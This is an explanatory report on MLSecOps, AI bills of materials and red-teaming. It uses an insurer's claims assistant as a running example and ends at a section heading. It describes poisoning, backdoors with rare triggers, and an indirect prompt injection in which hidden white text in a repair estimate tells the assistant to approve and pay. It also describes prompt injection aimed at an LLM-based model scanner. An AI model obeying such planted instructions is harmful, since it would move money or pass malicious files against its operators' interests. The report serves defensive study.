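# MLSecOps, AI Bills of Materials and AI Red-Teaming: What Each Covers, Where They Overlap and What They Miss

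## The parts of a machine-learning system and the ways they are attacked

MLSecOps, AI bills of materials and AI red-teaming are used to secure machine-learning systems. MLSecOps is the process of building security controls into every stage of the automated pipeline that trains, deploys and monitors models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of the models, datasets and software in a system and where they came from. In AI red-teaming, people or programs attack a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. All three apply to the whole machine-learning system, which includes the model and the data, code, settings, tools and machines it needs.

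### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to help its staff settle small claims. It downloads a language model from a public hub, a website where developers share models. The model is open-weight, meaning that its maker lets anyone have its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with access to the files that hold the weights can copy, alter or replace them. The insurer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on several years of past claims so that it learns the vocabulary and habits of the claims department. When a new claim arrives, the assistant reads it with its attachments, searches the policy documents for the clauses that apply and drafts a decision. It can also send a small payment through a software tool.

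| Part | Role in the assistant | Where the insurer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General ability to read and write | The public hub |
| Fine-tuning data | Past claims and decisions, as training examples | Its own archive, much of which claimants wrote |
| Adapted weights | The numbers that result from fine-tuning | Its own training run |
| Software packages | Load the model, run it, connect it to other programs | Mostly open-source projects |
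| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every claim | Its own developers |
| Document store | The policy documents that the assistant searches | Its own departments |
| Payment tool | Sends money on request, up to a limit | Its own finance systems |
| Hosting | The machines and accounts on which all this runs | A cloud provider |

The claims assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it pairs a model with a searchable store. It is also an agent, a program that takes its own actions towards a goal someone else set. Both definitions are from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST.

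Several of these parts come from outside the insurer, and together they make up its supply chain. Ngo, a Microsoft author writing for the industry group SAFECode, also includes the programmers' editing tools, their scripts and the training hardware. She adds that the origin of open-source components is often hard to trace. The insurer did not see how the base model's maker trained it, and the maker does not know that the insurer uses the model to help pay windscreen claims.

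So the insurer needs a way to check that the file it runs is the one the maker released. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and changing even a single weight changes the hash. In the simplest use, described by Vassilev and colleagues, a provider publishes the hashes of its data, and whoever downloads the data recomputes the hashes and compares them. A hash alone is weak evidence of who issued it, since an attacker who can replace a file on a web page may also be able to replace the hash printed next to it. A signature addresses this by providing cryptographic proof that a named party vouched for the file and that the file has not changed since.

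Provenance is the wider record of where an artifact came from and what people did to it. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a verifiable AI bill of materials, would build that record by signing the hash of every dataset, code package and weights file and linking each one to its sources. All of this concerns identity and history, so a publisher can still put a valid signature on a poisoned dataset. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" does not have to mean "secure".

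### Why ordinary software security does not carry over whole

Much of ordinary software security also applies to machine-learning systems, because they are software and can fail in all the usual ways. Safronov and colleagues reject the view that existing software rules can handle AI, but that view is partly right. Defences specific to AI will not protect an insurer that neglects passwords and patches. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, describes incidents that required no knowledge of machine learning. In the ShadowRay case, weak authentication let attackers seize computing resources and take data. At the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, one misconfiguration exposed credentials and, through them, the company's code. The survey also cites IBM researchers who showed that an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and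 steal models on widely used commercial platforms.

The first difference from ordinary software is how a model gets its behaviour. In an ordinary claims program, a developer wrote the rule that sends claims over a certain sum to a human, and a colleague can find that line and check it. The assistant instead learned what a routine claim looks like from thousands of past decisions, so anyone who can change those examples can change its behaviour without touching the code.

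A reviewer also cannot read a trained model's behaviour from its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, none of which individually means "approve claims from this garage". *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, warns that malicious behaviour inside a model may escape notice for this reason. Security teams have to rely on indirect methods such as adversarial testing, and the tools that try to explain a model's decisions have limited power to reveal a hidden backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues similarly write that ordinary vulnerability scans of model files handle some supply-chain risks, but that finding a flaw someone trained into the weights takes new methods.

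The same model can also give somewhat different answers to the same input, as OpenSSF notes, so a model that passes a test once may fail it later. OpenSSF adds that many defences here are only probabilistic, and hard to rely on against an adversary who can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of injection attempts and, for simplicity, that the attempts are independent. Someone who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cryptography offers formal proofs of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues say that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

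If the insurer fine-tunes its model each quarter on new claims, it deploys a different model each time under the same name, and last quarter's test results apply to a model no longer in use. OpenSSF points out that every retraining cycle is another chance to take in manipulated data, including slow poisoning that gradually degrades a model, and that frequent updates leave little room for manual review. Developers can sometimes verify ordinary software by recompiling the source and checking that they get the same program. Running a training pipeline twice is unlikely to produce the same model, so OpenSSF suggests tests for "approximate" reproduction instead.

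### The main attacks

The first attack, *malicious code in a model file*, is the most familiar to conventional security teams because it is a form of ordinary malware. Some model formats can hold executable code along with the weights, and that code runs when a computer loads the file. If the insurer loads an infected file, the attacker may control a machine before the assistant has read any claims.

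In *data poisoning*, an attacker controls part of the training data. The claims assistant is vulnerable because claimants write the claims, and this year's claims become next year's training examples. A fraud ring could file many small, plausible claims through one repair shop until the model treats that shop's invoices as routine. The base model is also exposed because developers gather its training text from across the web. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers may be able to buy some of the domains on a dataset's list of web addresses and put their own material there.

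A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, an odd phrase in a claim could make the assistant approve it. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or by altering the weights directly, and they choose a rare trigger so that the model behaves normally in everyday tests. The insurer's own training may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in a base model survived fine-tuning.

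In *evasion*, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input, often only slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from computer vision, where models mistook altered stop signs for speed-limit signs. A claimant could keep rewording a letter until the assistant rates a doubtful claim as a clean one.

*Prompt injection* places text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form. In the direct form, the user types the instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them in something the model will read later. For example, a repair estimate could include an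 instruction to approve the claim and pay, written in white text on a white background. Because this assistant has a payment tool, the attack can move real money.

*Theft* can target the model or the data behind it. OpenSSF describes one attacker who copies an unprotected model file from a server, and another who repeatedly queries an interface with no rate limit until the answers are enough to build a replica. The base model is already public, so the insurer's main concern is the claims data, which includes injuries and addresses. Models can memorise such text and repeat it. Vassilev and colleagues report that prompting certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person.

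Different attacks require very different levels of access. Poisoning requires some control over training data, while changing the weights directly requires control of the model itself. Indirect prompt injection only requires writing a document that the assistant will read, which any policyholder can do. The attacks also enter the system at different times. Malicious code and backdoors can be in a file before the insurer deploys anything, so in principle someone could look for them then. An injected instruction can arrive in the mail after deployment, when every file in the system may still match its hash.

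### Older practices behind the new ones

MLSecOps descends from DevSecOps. DevOps joined the work of writing software with the work of running it and automated the steps in between to speed up releases. Security lagged behind, according to OpenSSF, because teams still treated it as a checkpoint at the end of a release. DevSecOps moved the checks earlier ("shift-left"), so that scans of the code and its outside packages run in the same automated steps that build the program. MLOps, which *Towards Secure MLOps* dates to 2015, applied DevOps methods to models and added things that ordinary software does not need, such as dataset versioning and continuous retraining. MLSecOps adds security to MLOps as DevSecOps did to DevOps, over a lifecycle that OpenSSF divides into nine stages.

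The AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components and how they depend on each other. Friedman (2019), in *Progress on Software Component Transparency*, compared the SBOM to the ingredient list on groceries. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, announced a first meeting on software component transparency for 19 July 2018 (*Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency*, 2018). It published its minimum elements for an SBOM in July 2021, after an executive order directed it to. Safronov and colleagues say that NTIA formalised the SBOM in 2018, on a model from manufacturing, though "formalised" may be a little strong for that year.

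When researchers found a severe flaw in log4j, a small utility used inside thousands of other programs, firms with SBOMs could quickly work out whether they had it and where, according to NTIA (2022). The agency was describing its own project and gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because searching a list is faster than searching every program. An SBOM for the claims assistant would help in the same way with its software packages. It might well omit the training data, the base model and the weights, as Ngo says of SBOMs for AI systems generally, and AI bills of materials exist to fill that gap.

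Red-teaming is much older than MLSecOps or AI bills of materials. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to Prussian military war games in the early nineteenth century and, in the United States, to simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the government during the Cold War. Some members of one's own forces played the enemy and probed the defences for weak points. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) connects the colour red with the Soviet Union. People in network security later used the name for a narrower job. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes people with offensive hacking skills trying to get unauthorised access to a specific physical or digital target.

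That kind of exercise has a fairly clear result, because the team either gets in or does not. CSET observes that the term is less clearly defined in AI. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues applies it to any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and potential misuse, so getting in is no longer the only measure of success. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red-teaming as a specialised development of network red-teaming, so that testers also examine the parts of a system that are not AI. In the insurer's case, those would include the payment tool and the cloud accounts.

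## MLSecOps as a way of running the whole pipeline

The organisations that promote MLSecOps agree that security controls belong in every stage of the pipeline, but they disagree about what else the term covers and who thought of it.

### Rival definitions

The broadest definition of MLSecOps comes from Protect AI, a company that sells security software for machine learning. Snyk's *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*, a podcast episode with Protect AI's chief executive, lists its five pillars: supply chain vulnerabilities; model provenance; governance, risk and compliance; trusted AI; and adversarial machine learning. It is unclear when the company settled on these five, but Intellyx's *Protect AI* (2023), a short analyst's brief from that October, already mentions three.

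Of the five pillars, "trusted AI" stretches the meaning of "security" furthest. In a Forbes article, Swanson includes in it the requirement that systems make decisions without regard to race, gender or age. Suppose the claims assistant offers older claimants less because it learned from the decisions of staff who did the same. This is a serious fault that involves no attacker, but Protect AI's definition makes it an MLSecOps problem. TechRadar's *Should organizations consider MLSecOps in their cybersecurity strategy?* repeats the five pillars but also describes MLSecOps as exclusively about security, which is hard to reconcile with a pillar about fairness.

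OpenSSF defines MLSecOps more narrowly. Its guide, published in August 2025, goes through MLOps stage by stage, describes what an attacker could do at each, and divides responsibility among machine-learning developers, security staff and operations teams. It treats MLSecOps as an addition to ordinary security, which an organisation should already have in good order. According to OpenSSF, staff at Dell and Ericsson wrote the guide after finding little practical advice on securing machine-learning pipelines with open-source tools, and they built on an earlier Ericsson paper for telecom networks.

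*The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025), an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents MLSecOps as the response to attacks on how machines learn and argues that traditional security is badly inadequate against them. The article promotes an overview of MLOps by the Alliance's DevSecOps working group, so the people making the case for MLSecOps as a new field already work in DevSecOps.

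Academics use the term SecMLOps. Carleton University's *New Publication Conceptualizing the Secure Machine Learning Operations (SecMLOps) Paradigm* describes the first paper on it, which the university's researchers presented in December 2022. They defined it as MLOps extended with security considerations, and sorted the work under people, processes, technology, governance and compliance. Their approach differs from OpenSSF's mostly in emphasizing roles and policies more and tools less. *Towards Secure MLOps* lists another name, DevSecMLOps, from a 2025 framework by Panchumarthi.

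In *Introducing MLSecOps*, a set of conference slides, Neelou (2022) claims to have coined the term in 2017. A vendor's blog post, Robust Intelligence (2023), supports this, but its writer calls him a colleague and had organised a competition with him. Both statements came at least five years later, so the date is not established. Intellyx's brief calls MLSecOps "Protect AI's term", which can't mean that the company was first to use it in print, since Neelou's slides are older than the brief.

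### The nine stages at the insurer

OpenSSF maps its nine stages to OWASP's list of the top ten machine-learning risks. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes rankings of software weaknesses. The stages have an order, but in practice many run in parallel.

In *planning and design*, the main danger is leaving something out. If the insurer's plan includes no check on the model from the public hub, a backdoor in that model can reach production because nobody was assigned to look for it. The control is threat modelling, in which staff draw the path a claim takes from the inbox to the payment tool and write down what an attacker could do at each step.

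*Data engineering* means collecting and cleaning past claims, which may already include a fraud ring's forgeries. OpenSSF recommends giving every source a trust level, separating sources with different trust levels and giving them separate access rights, and never overwriting the raw data. The insurer could then give claims that an investigator reviewed a higher trust level than claims processed without review. If it later discovered forgeries, it could rebuild the training set without them.

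During *experimentation*, data scientists try out models and settings on real claims. One of them might install a charting package to track training, unaware that an attacker has altered it to send the training data elsewhere. To prevent this, the insurer can confine the work to a secured environment with tools from approved sources. This control is probably unpopular, because trying out new packages is a large part of data scientists' work.

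*Pipeline development and testing* turns a successful experiment into an automatic routine. At this stage, an attacker can tamper with the test instead of the model. If someone removes the known fraudulent claims from the test data, a model that lets fraud through will get an excellent score. Version control and integrity protection for the test data would expose the deletion. Ordinary code scanners would not help much because, as OpenSSF points out, they can flag a dangerous file permission but not an inadequate evaluation script.

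In *continuous integration*, a build system assembles and tests the software each time somebody changes it. An attacker can publish a malicious package with a name similar to that of one of the insurer's internal packages, so that the build system fetches it instead. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a real case in which users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, installed an impostor package during routine updates, and it stole their keys to remote machines. The insurer should isolate its build system and scan outside packages before using them.

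*Continuous deployment* puts the tested software or model into service automatically. Someone who can write to the insurer's model store could swap the approved model for an altered one after testing. The receiving machine should therefore verify the model's signature and reject outdated versions, which may contain a weakness the insurer has since fixed.

In *continuous training*, the pipeline retrains the model on new data. Each quarterly retraining gives a fraud ring another chance to poison the model, so the insurer needs to validate each new batch of data and compare each new model with earlier ones.

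*Model serving* is the live operation of the assistant. An attacker could flood it with long documents until it slowed down or failed, perhaps in the week after a storm. A cap on requests from each client limits the damage. The OWASP list has no separate entry for prompt injection, and OpenSSF wrote its guide mainly for classic machine learning rather than for language models. This is a significant gap for the assistant, because the insurer would have to add the hidden instruction in a repair estimate to its threat list itself and set guardrails against it.

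The last stage is *monitoring*. An attacker can submit claims that are harmless but statistically extreme, so that each one sets off an alarm. After enough false alarms, the team stops looking. OpenSSF suggests sorting events by significance and grouping related errors, which helps people see a pattern across alarms that would otherwise seem unrelated.

### Two approved sources and one changed setting

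Suppose the insurer trains its assistant on two sources of claims, both approved for training. Investigators have reviewed every claim in the first, but claims in the second had only a basic check. A configuration file sets the pipeline to draw half of its examples from each. In an attack that OpenSSF describes, someone edits the file so that 70% of the examples come from the less reliable source.

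Nobody has altered any claims. Each file still matches its hash, the fields have the right format, and statistical checks on each source give the same results as last month. But the less reliable source has grown from 50% to 70% of the training data, so the model now trains on 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as much of whatever is wrong with it. If 1% of the decisions in the reviewed source and 6% in the other are wrong, the share of wrong examples in the whole training set rises from 3.5% to 4.5%. If a fraud ring's claims are all in the less reliable source, their share of the training set rises by 40% without the ring filing any more.

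OpenSSF notes that the attacker is often a malicious insider. Two of its general data controls would work here if the insurer also applied them to settings. The first is formal change control, which would require a second person to approve the edit. The second is labeling every example with its source and trust level, so that the pipeline could check the mix just before training and stop if it differed from the approved split.

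Both controls can fail. The insider may be the person who approves changes. A colleague might also propose 70/30 for an honest reason, such as a shortage of reviewed claims, and that edit would look the same as a malicious one, so the approver has to know why the split was 50/50.

### Why retraining reopens earlier decisions

Continuous training usually begins when monitoring software detects that the model's performance has dropped or that new claims no longer resemble the old ones. Engineers call this drift. The pipeline then collects fresh data, trains a new model, tests it and deploys it if the results are good enough. OpenSSF counts this as a separate stage, although it repeats earlier ones.

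The insurer's earlier checks don't cover everything that goes into a rerun. Staff approved the training data in January, but by April the archive holds three more months of claims, written by people nobody vetted. The starting weights may also have changed. In one of OpenSSF's examples, an insider replaces them just before a scheduled run, and training proceeds as normal because the new file appears valid.

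Some of the new examples may also have been written by the assistant itself. If it drafts a decision and a busy clerk accepts the draft, that decision becomes training data the next quarter. An error can reinforce itself this way without an attacker, and OpenSSF warns that the resulting drift can be hard to correct.

Gradual attacks are hard to catch with automatic checks that compare each model only with the previous one. Suppose an alarm goes off when the approval rate for a repair shop rises by more than 5% in a quarter. A fraud ring that raises its own shop's rate by 4% each quarter never sets it off, and after a year the rate is 1.04⁴, or about 1.17, times what it was. A comparison with a fixed starting point would catch the ring in the second quarter, when the total rise reaches about 8%. OpenSSF recommends keeping a reference model from the experimentation stage, signed and protected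 against changes, which could serve as that starting point. But repair shops sometimes improve, and prices and cars change, so someone must update the reference from time to time, and a patient attacker can wait for the update.

Retraining happens too often for people to review every model by hand, so much depends on the automatic test before deployment. For safety-critical systems, OpenSSF suggests running that test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer where others cannot read the test data or tamper with the result. The environment issues an attestation, a signed statement that links the model, the test set and the score so that no one can misreport the result. The deployment system then accepts only models that score above a chosen threshold. The test can still miss failures that the test set doesn't cover. For example, a model that can't recognise an accident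 can pass if the test set contains no staged accidents.

### Who owns which control

OpenSSF assigns job roles to every stage, and a product security engineer takes part in all nine.

| Stage | Who works with the security engineer |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Solution architect, machine-learning engineer |
| Data engineering | Data engineer |
| Experimentation | Data scientist |
| Pipeline development and testing | Data scientist, software developer, test engineer |
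| Continuous integration | Machine-learning engineer, test engineer, infrastructure engineer |
| Continuous deployment | Machine-learning engineer, infrastructure engineer |
| Continuous training | Machine-learning engineer |
| Model serving | Machine-learning engineer |
| Monitoring | Machine-learning engineer |

Under this allocation, the data engineer has no part in continuous training, even though every run takes in new data. The insurer would do well to add the data engineer there. The file that sets the 50/50 split, for example, could go unwatched. The data engineer knows how far to trust each source and the machine-learning engineer runs the pipeline that reads the file, so each could reasonably assume that the other was watching it.

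*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines eight roles, from the business stakeholder who sets policy to a dedicated SecMLOps engineer who tests security and leads incident response. In its illustrative case study, every model update needs approval from both the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer. The paper acknowledges that small teams may have to merge roles, which weakens this kind of double check. If four people run the claims assistant, for example, two of them may end up approving each other's work.

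### Attackers with valid credentials

Many of these controls assume that an attacker will break the pipeline's rules, but someone with a stolen login can do harm without breaking them. The research by IBM's X-Force security team on such attackers covered platforms including Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI, according to *Towards Secure MLOps*. An intruder could poison data, steal models, and exploit production pipelines and the large data stores connected to them.

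An attack like this doesn't require a flaw in the platform's software. The platform lets authorised people change data, start training and deploy models, so anyone who has their credentials can do the same. Signatures may not help, because a pipeline that signs every model it produces will also sign the one that an intruder trained on poisoned claims.

The survey also describes a red-team exercise on Microsoft's Azure machine-learning services. The testers started with compromised credentials for an ordinary account, gained administrator access, corrupted the model's outputs and copied out sensitive training data. Such credentials are often easy to find because developers leave them in source code or in plain text. Data scientists' notebooks also often run with broad permissions.

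The remedies are mostly conventional: short-lived credentials, permissions limited to what the job requires, and logs that someone reviews. At the insurer, the account that retrains the model should have no access to the payment tool, and the person who starts a training run should not be able to deploy the resulting model alone.

### A case study in pedestrian detection

Zhang and colleagues ran attack tests and measured the costs, which is more informative than listing good practices. They applied their framework to a published system that detects pedestrians in street images, a component that self-driving cars need. They started with a diagram of how data moves through the system and rated each of its 16 elements for six kinds of threat, including spoofing, tampering and denial of service. Six of the 96 ratings were "high", and five of those concerned the incoming images or the channel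 that brings them in.

They derived ten security controls and a set of policies from this analysis. One policy requires a "golden dataset" of verified clean examples, at least a tenth the size of the training data, as a reference for detecting poisoned data. Another allows a model into production only if it retains at least 80% of its normal performance under specified attacks.

They then reproduced the detector, trained it on 2,975 street images from German cities and attacked it in three ways. Their poisoning attack moved the labels of 10% of pedestrians onto other objects, such as trees and streetlights. The second attack, the fast gradient sign method, alters an image x at the moment of use:

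x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here L is the model's error, and ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel to increase that error. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε (0.03 in the main test) in that direction. DeepFool, the third attack, searches step by step for the smallest change that will make the model misclassify the image.

Against these, the researchers combined four defences. They pasted patches of training images into one another to dilute poisoned examples, and stopped training once performance on separate validation images no longer improved. They also trained the model on attacked images, which is called adversarial training, and used distillation to transfer what a larger model had learned to a smaller one. The measure is the log-average miss rate: roughly, the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, averaged over nine permitted levels of false alarm.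 These are the results for people who are reasonably large and visible in the picture:

| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and fast gradient sign | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| Fast gradient sign and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

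The defences clearly work against these attacks, but they lower performance by 1.5 percentage points when there is no attack. Whether they are worth using depends on how often attacks happen, because a car that is never attacked gets no benefit from them and misses more pedestrians.

The defended model also took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39, and security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12–15% more processor cycles. In a separate comparison, the miss rate rose from 11.3% with no defence to 16.35% with moderate adversarial training and 23.65% with twice that strength, and training rose from 290 passes through the data to 320 and 450. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main table, where a model with the same moderate strength of adversarial training missed only 11.4%. The two experiments used somewhat different settings, so the 1.5-point penalty may hold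 only for a well-tuned combination.

The study is weaker evidence for SecMLOps than the table suggests. The attacks tested defences from two of the ten controls, adversarial training and input validation. The researchers count image pasting and early stopping as input validation, although neither inspects an input. They did not attack the access rules, signatures, audit logs or division of labour among eight roles, which make up most of the framework. They also found that adversarial training with early stopping sometimes matched or beat the full combination of defences. A team could use adversarial training, an established technique, without adopting SecMLOps.

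The numbers also don't apply to the claims assistant. Zhang and colleagues say that their settings could be counterproductive in other fields, and that language models need defences that work on the meaning of text rather than on small changes to pixels.

There is less evidence about whole pipelines. *Towards Secure MLOps* reports that case studies in Panchumarthi's 2025 framework showed better detection of vulnerabilities, fewer false positives and faster detection of drift, but its summary doesn't include the size of these gains. The survey also puts the MLOps market at $2.2 billion in 2024 and lists Netflix and Uber among the companies with full MLOps systems. This indicates how many pipelines there are to secure, but little about how many firms secure them. OpenSSF provides no figures for adoption or effect, so its nine stages are best read as expert advice.

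### Is it only DevSecOps under a vendor's name?

Protect AI promotes MLSecOps and also sells products for it, which is a good reason for suspicion. Other evidence suggests that much of MLSecOps is existing security practice. Neelou, who claims to have invented the term, subtitled his slides "DevSecOps for Software 2.0". OpenSSF aimed to extend tools from secure DevOps, and it considers one of them, a framework for recording how software was built, useful at all nine stages. Eight of the ten controls that Zhang and colleagues propose could equally be used for ordinary software such as a payroll system: encryption, access control, signatures, backup systems, protection against flooding, multi-factor login, permission policies and audit logs. The main remedy for the IBM findings is also better handling of credentials.

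OpenSSF replies that attacks on data and models do not correspond neatly to ordinary software risks. It also admits that existing tools, including its own, deal poorly with model weights, the origin of training data and resistance to adversarial inputs. The argument is right about fewer risks than its supporters imply. DevSecOps can address even the 70/30 attack, since any careful team reviews changes to its configuration files. But it gives teams no reason to measure the mix of sources before training, check whether the test claims still contain enough fraud, or compare this quarter's model with one from two years ago. Those controls are needed because the system learns its behaviour from data and is then retrained.

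So an insurer with a strong DevSecOps team already has most of MLSecOps and lacks only the less mature part. A separate name may still help reach the data scientists and machine-learning engineers who now build much of this software. OpenSSF, citing a 2024 survey on security education, says that on average they know much less about security than conventional developers do. Many of them have never worked in a team that practised DevSecOps.

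## Checking models, data and packages that come from outside

Model supply-chain security is the part of MLSecOps that controls what may enter the pipeline. At the insurer, it covers the base model from the public hub, any datasets the company buys or downloads, and the open-source packages that load and run the model. A data scientist can bring in any of these with one line of code, quite possibly before the security team knows about the project.

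Before using a downloaded model, the insurer needs to know whether the file is safe to open, whether it is the file the producer released, and whether the model behaves as the producer claims. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. A file that is safe to open can contain a backdoored model, and an intruder at the producer can put malware into a genuine release.

The Australian government published guidance on these risks in October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined it in publishing a revised version in March 2026. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the revision, lists new sections on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing how models perform. The guidance is broad and mostly sensible, but it has no figures on how well its measures work. Academic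 researchers have measured how well some of these measures work, usually while testing their own tools.

### Why opening a model can run a program

A program saves a model by converting the objects in memory into a file, and loads it by rebuilding those objects. Many machine-learning libraries do this with pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions, such as creating a list, putting numbers in it, importing a function and calling that function with given arguments. A small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions in order.

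Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that the instructions to import and call functions let pickle rebuild almost any Python object. The same instructions make pickle dangerous, because a file can name nearly any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands. Programmers have known about the problem since at least 2011.

Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file stores a model's weights with a short description of how to arrange them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into place. The drawback is that the user's own library has to supply the program that turns those numbers into a working model.

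Some models need code that the library doesn't have, so hubs let a model's repository, the folder that holds its files, include custom code that runs when the model is loaded. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines this practice. An insurer that requires safetensors gains very little if it then agrees to run this code.

Pickle is still common, though how common depends on which repositories are counted. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle models, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only in that format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle in just 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

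The 44.9% and 9.3% figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study included old repositories and went by file extensions, while the later one covered only new repositories and checked doubtful files. Together, though, they suggest that most new models come in safer formats while people keep downloading the old ones. The insurer wants a recent language model, so it can probably get one in safetensors, but it should still check the other files in the folder. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file just to record the training settings.

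For those who must use pickle, PyTorch has a restricted loader that lets a file call only a short list of approved functions. It is now on by default. The joint guidance says safe formats and loading settings like this one rarely have significant downsides. That seems right for new models, but optimistic for the restricted loader. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would block. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. The developers of Flair, a library for analysing text, switch the protection off so that their models will load, and a user may never notice.

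The restricted loader may also be vulnerable. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack that gets past it, although Qin and colleagues wrote three months later that nobody had found a way to exploit the loader's approved list.

### What a scanner looks for

A model scanner usually reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Hugging Face runs several scanners, including the open-source PickleScan, on uploaded files and displays the results next to the model.

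You can't tell from a function's name what someone will use it for. Python's *getattr*, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it to reach something dangerous, but a popular family of image-recognition models needs it to load. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 files, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Users will soon learn to ignore the "caution" warning because it appears on a third of the files.

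Scanners also miss dangerous code. No list of dangerous functions is complete, because Python and its add-on libraries contain so many functions that can end up running a command. Models can also be packaged in many ways, and if a scanner unpacks a file differently from the machine-learning library, it may approve the file without checking the dangerous part.

Another approach is to open the model in isolation and watch what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present ModelShield, which loads a model, runs it on made-up input and records every request it makes to the operating system. ModelShield raises an alarm when the requests match one of 195 harmful patterns. One pattern is reading a file of login keys, connecting to an outside address and sending data of about the same size as the file.

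PickleBall, the tool by Kellas and colleagues, is a stricter loader. It analyses the source code of the library that made the model and works out which functions a normal model of that kind needs. When someone loads the model, PickleBall blocks the rest. Kellas and colleagues tested it and some rivals on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Ali and Case later ran more tools on the same files:

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
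|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file and looks for dangerous functions | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file and uses lists of dangerous and safe functions | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file and looks for dangerous functions and known flaws | 2 | 91 |
| ModelTracer | Opens the file and watches for a few suspicious requests | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful sequences of requests | 37 | 0 |
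| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows a fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows the functions that each library needs | 0 | 51 |

The two behaviour-based tools raised no false alarms but missed nearly half of the malicious files. The two loaders blocked every malicious file but also rejected many harmless models, with PyTorch's loader rejecting more than a third of the harmless ones.

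ModelShield's 37 misses are less serious than they look. In 23 cases the hidden code ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message, and one file had no malicious code. Most of the others needed Windows or a missing package, or had bugs. Whether a file is malicious if its hidden code only prints a message is partly a matter of judgment, but the insurer should reject it anyway, since whoever added the code could as easily have made it harmful.

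Results for a single scanner also vary widely between studies. Ali and Case report that Fickling, a tool that allows only a few functions, detected 2 of the 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues report that it missed 1.2% of the malicious files it could scan, although 83 of the 92 files in their collection were also in Ali and Case's. The difference must come mostly from versions, settings or what each team counted as a detection, so one such table is not a good enough reason to choose a scanner.

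Qin and colleagues' own tool, DITTO, traces what a pickle file would do without carrying out the risky steps. It picks out steps that involve unfamiliar functions and asks a language model whether they fit with ordinary loading. On 1,051 files, it missed no malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. However, 715 of the files came from the team's study of weaknesses in existing scanners, so the test wasn't fully independent of the tool's design.

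DITTO's results also depend heavily on which language model it uses. When the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker could also use prompt injection against the scanner, by writing text into the file that leads the language model to classify it as safe. The researchers tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but one attempt is weak evidence that it would catch others.

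### How rare malicious models are, and why it matters

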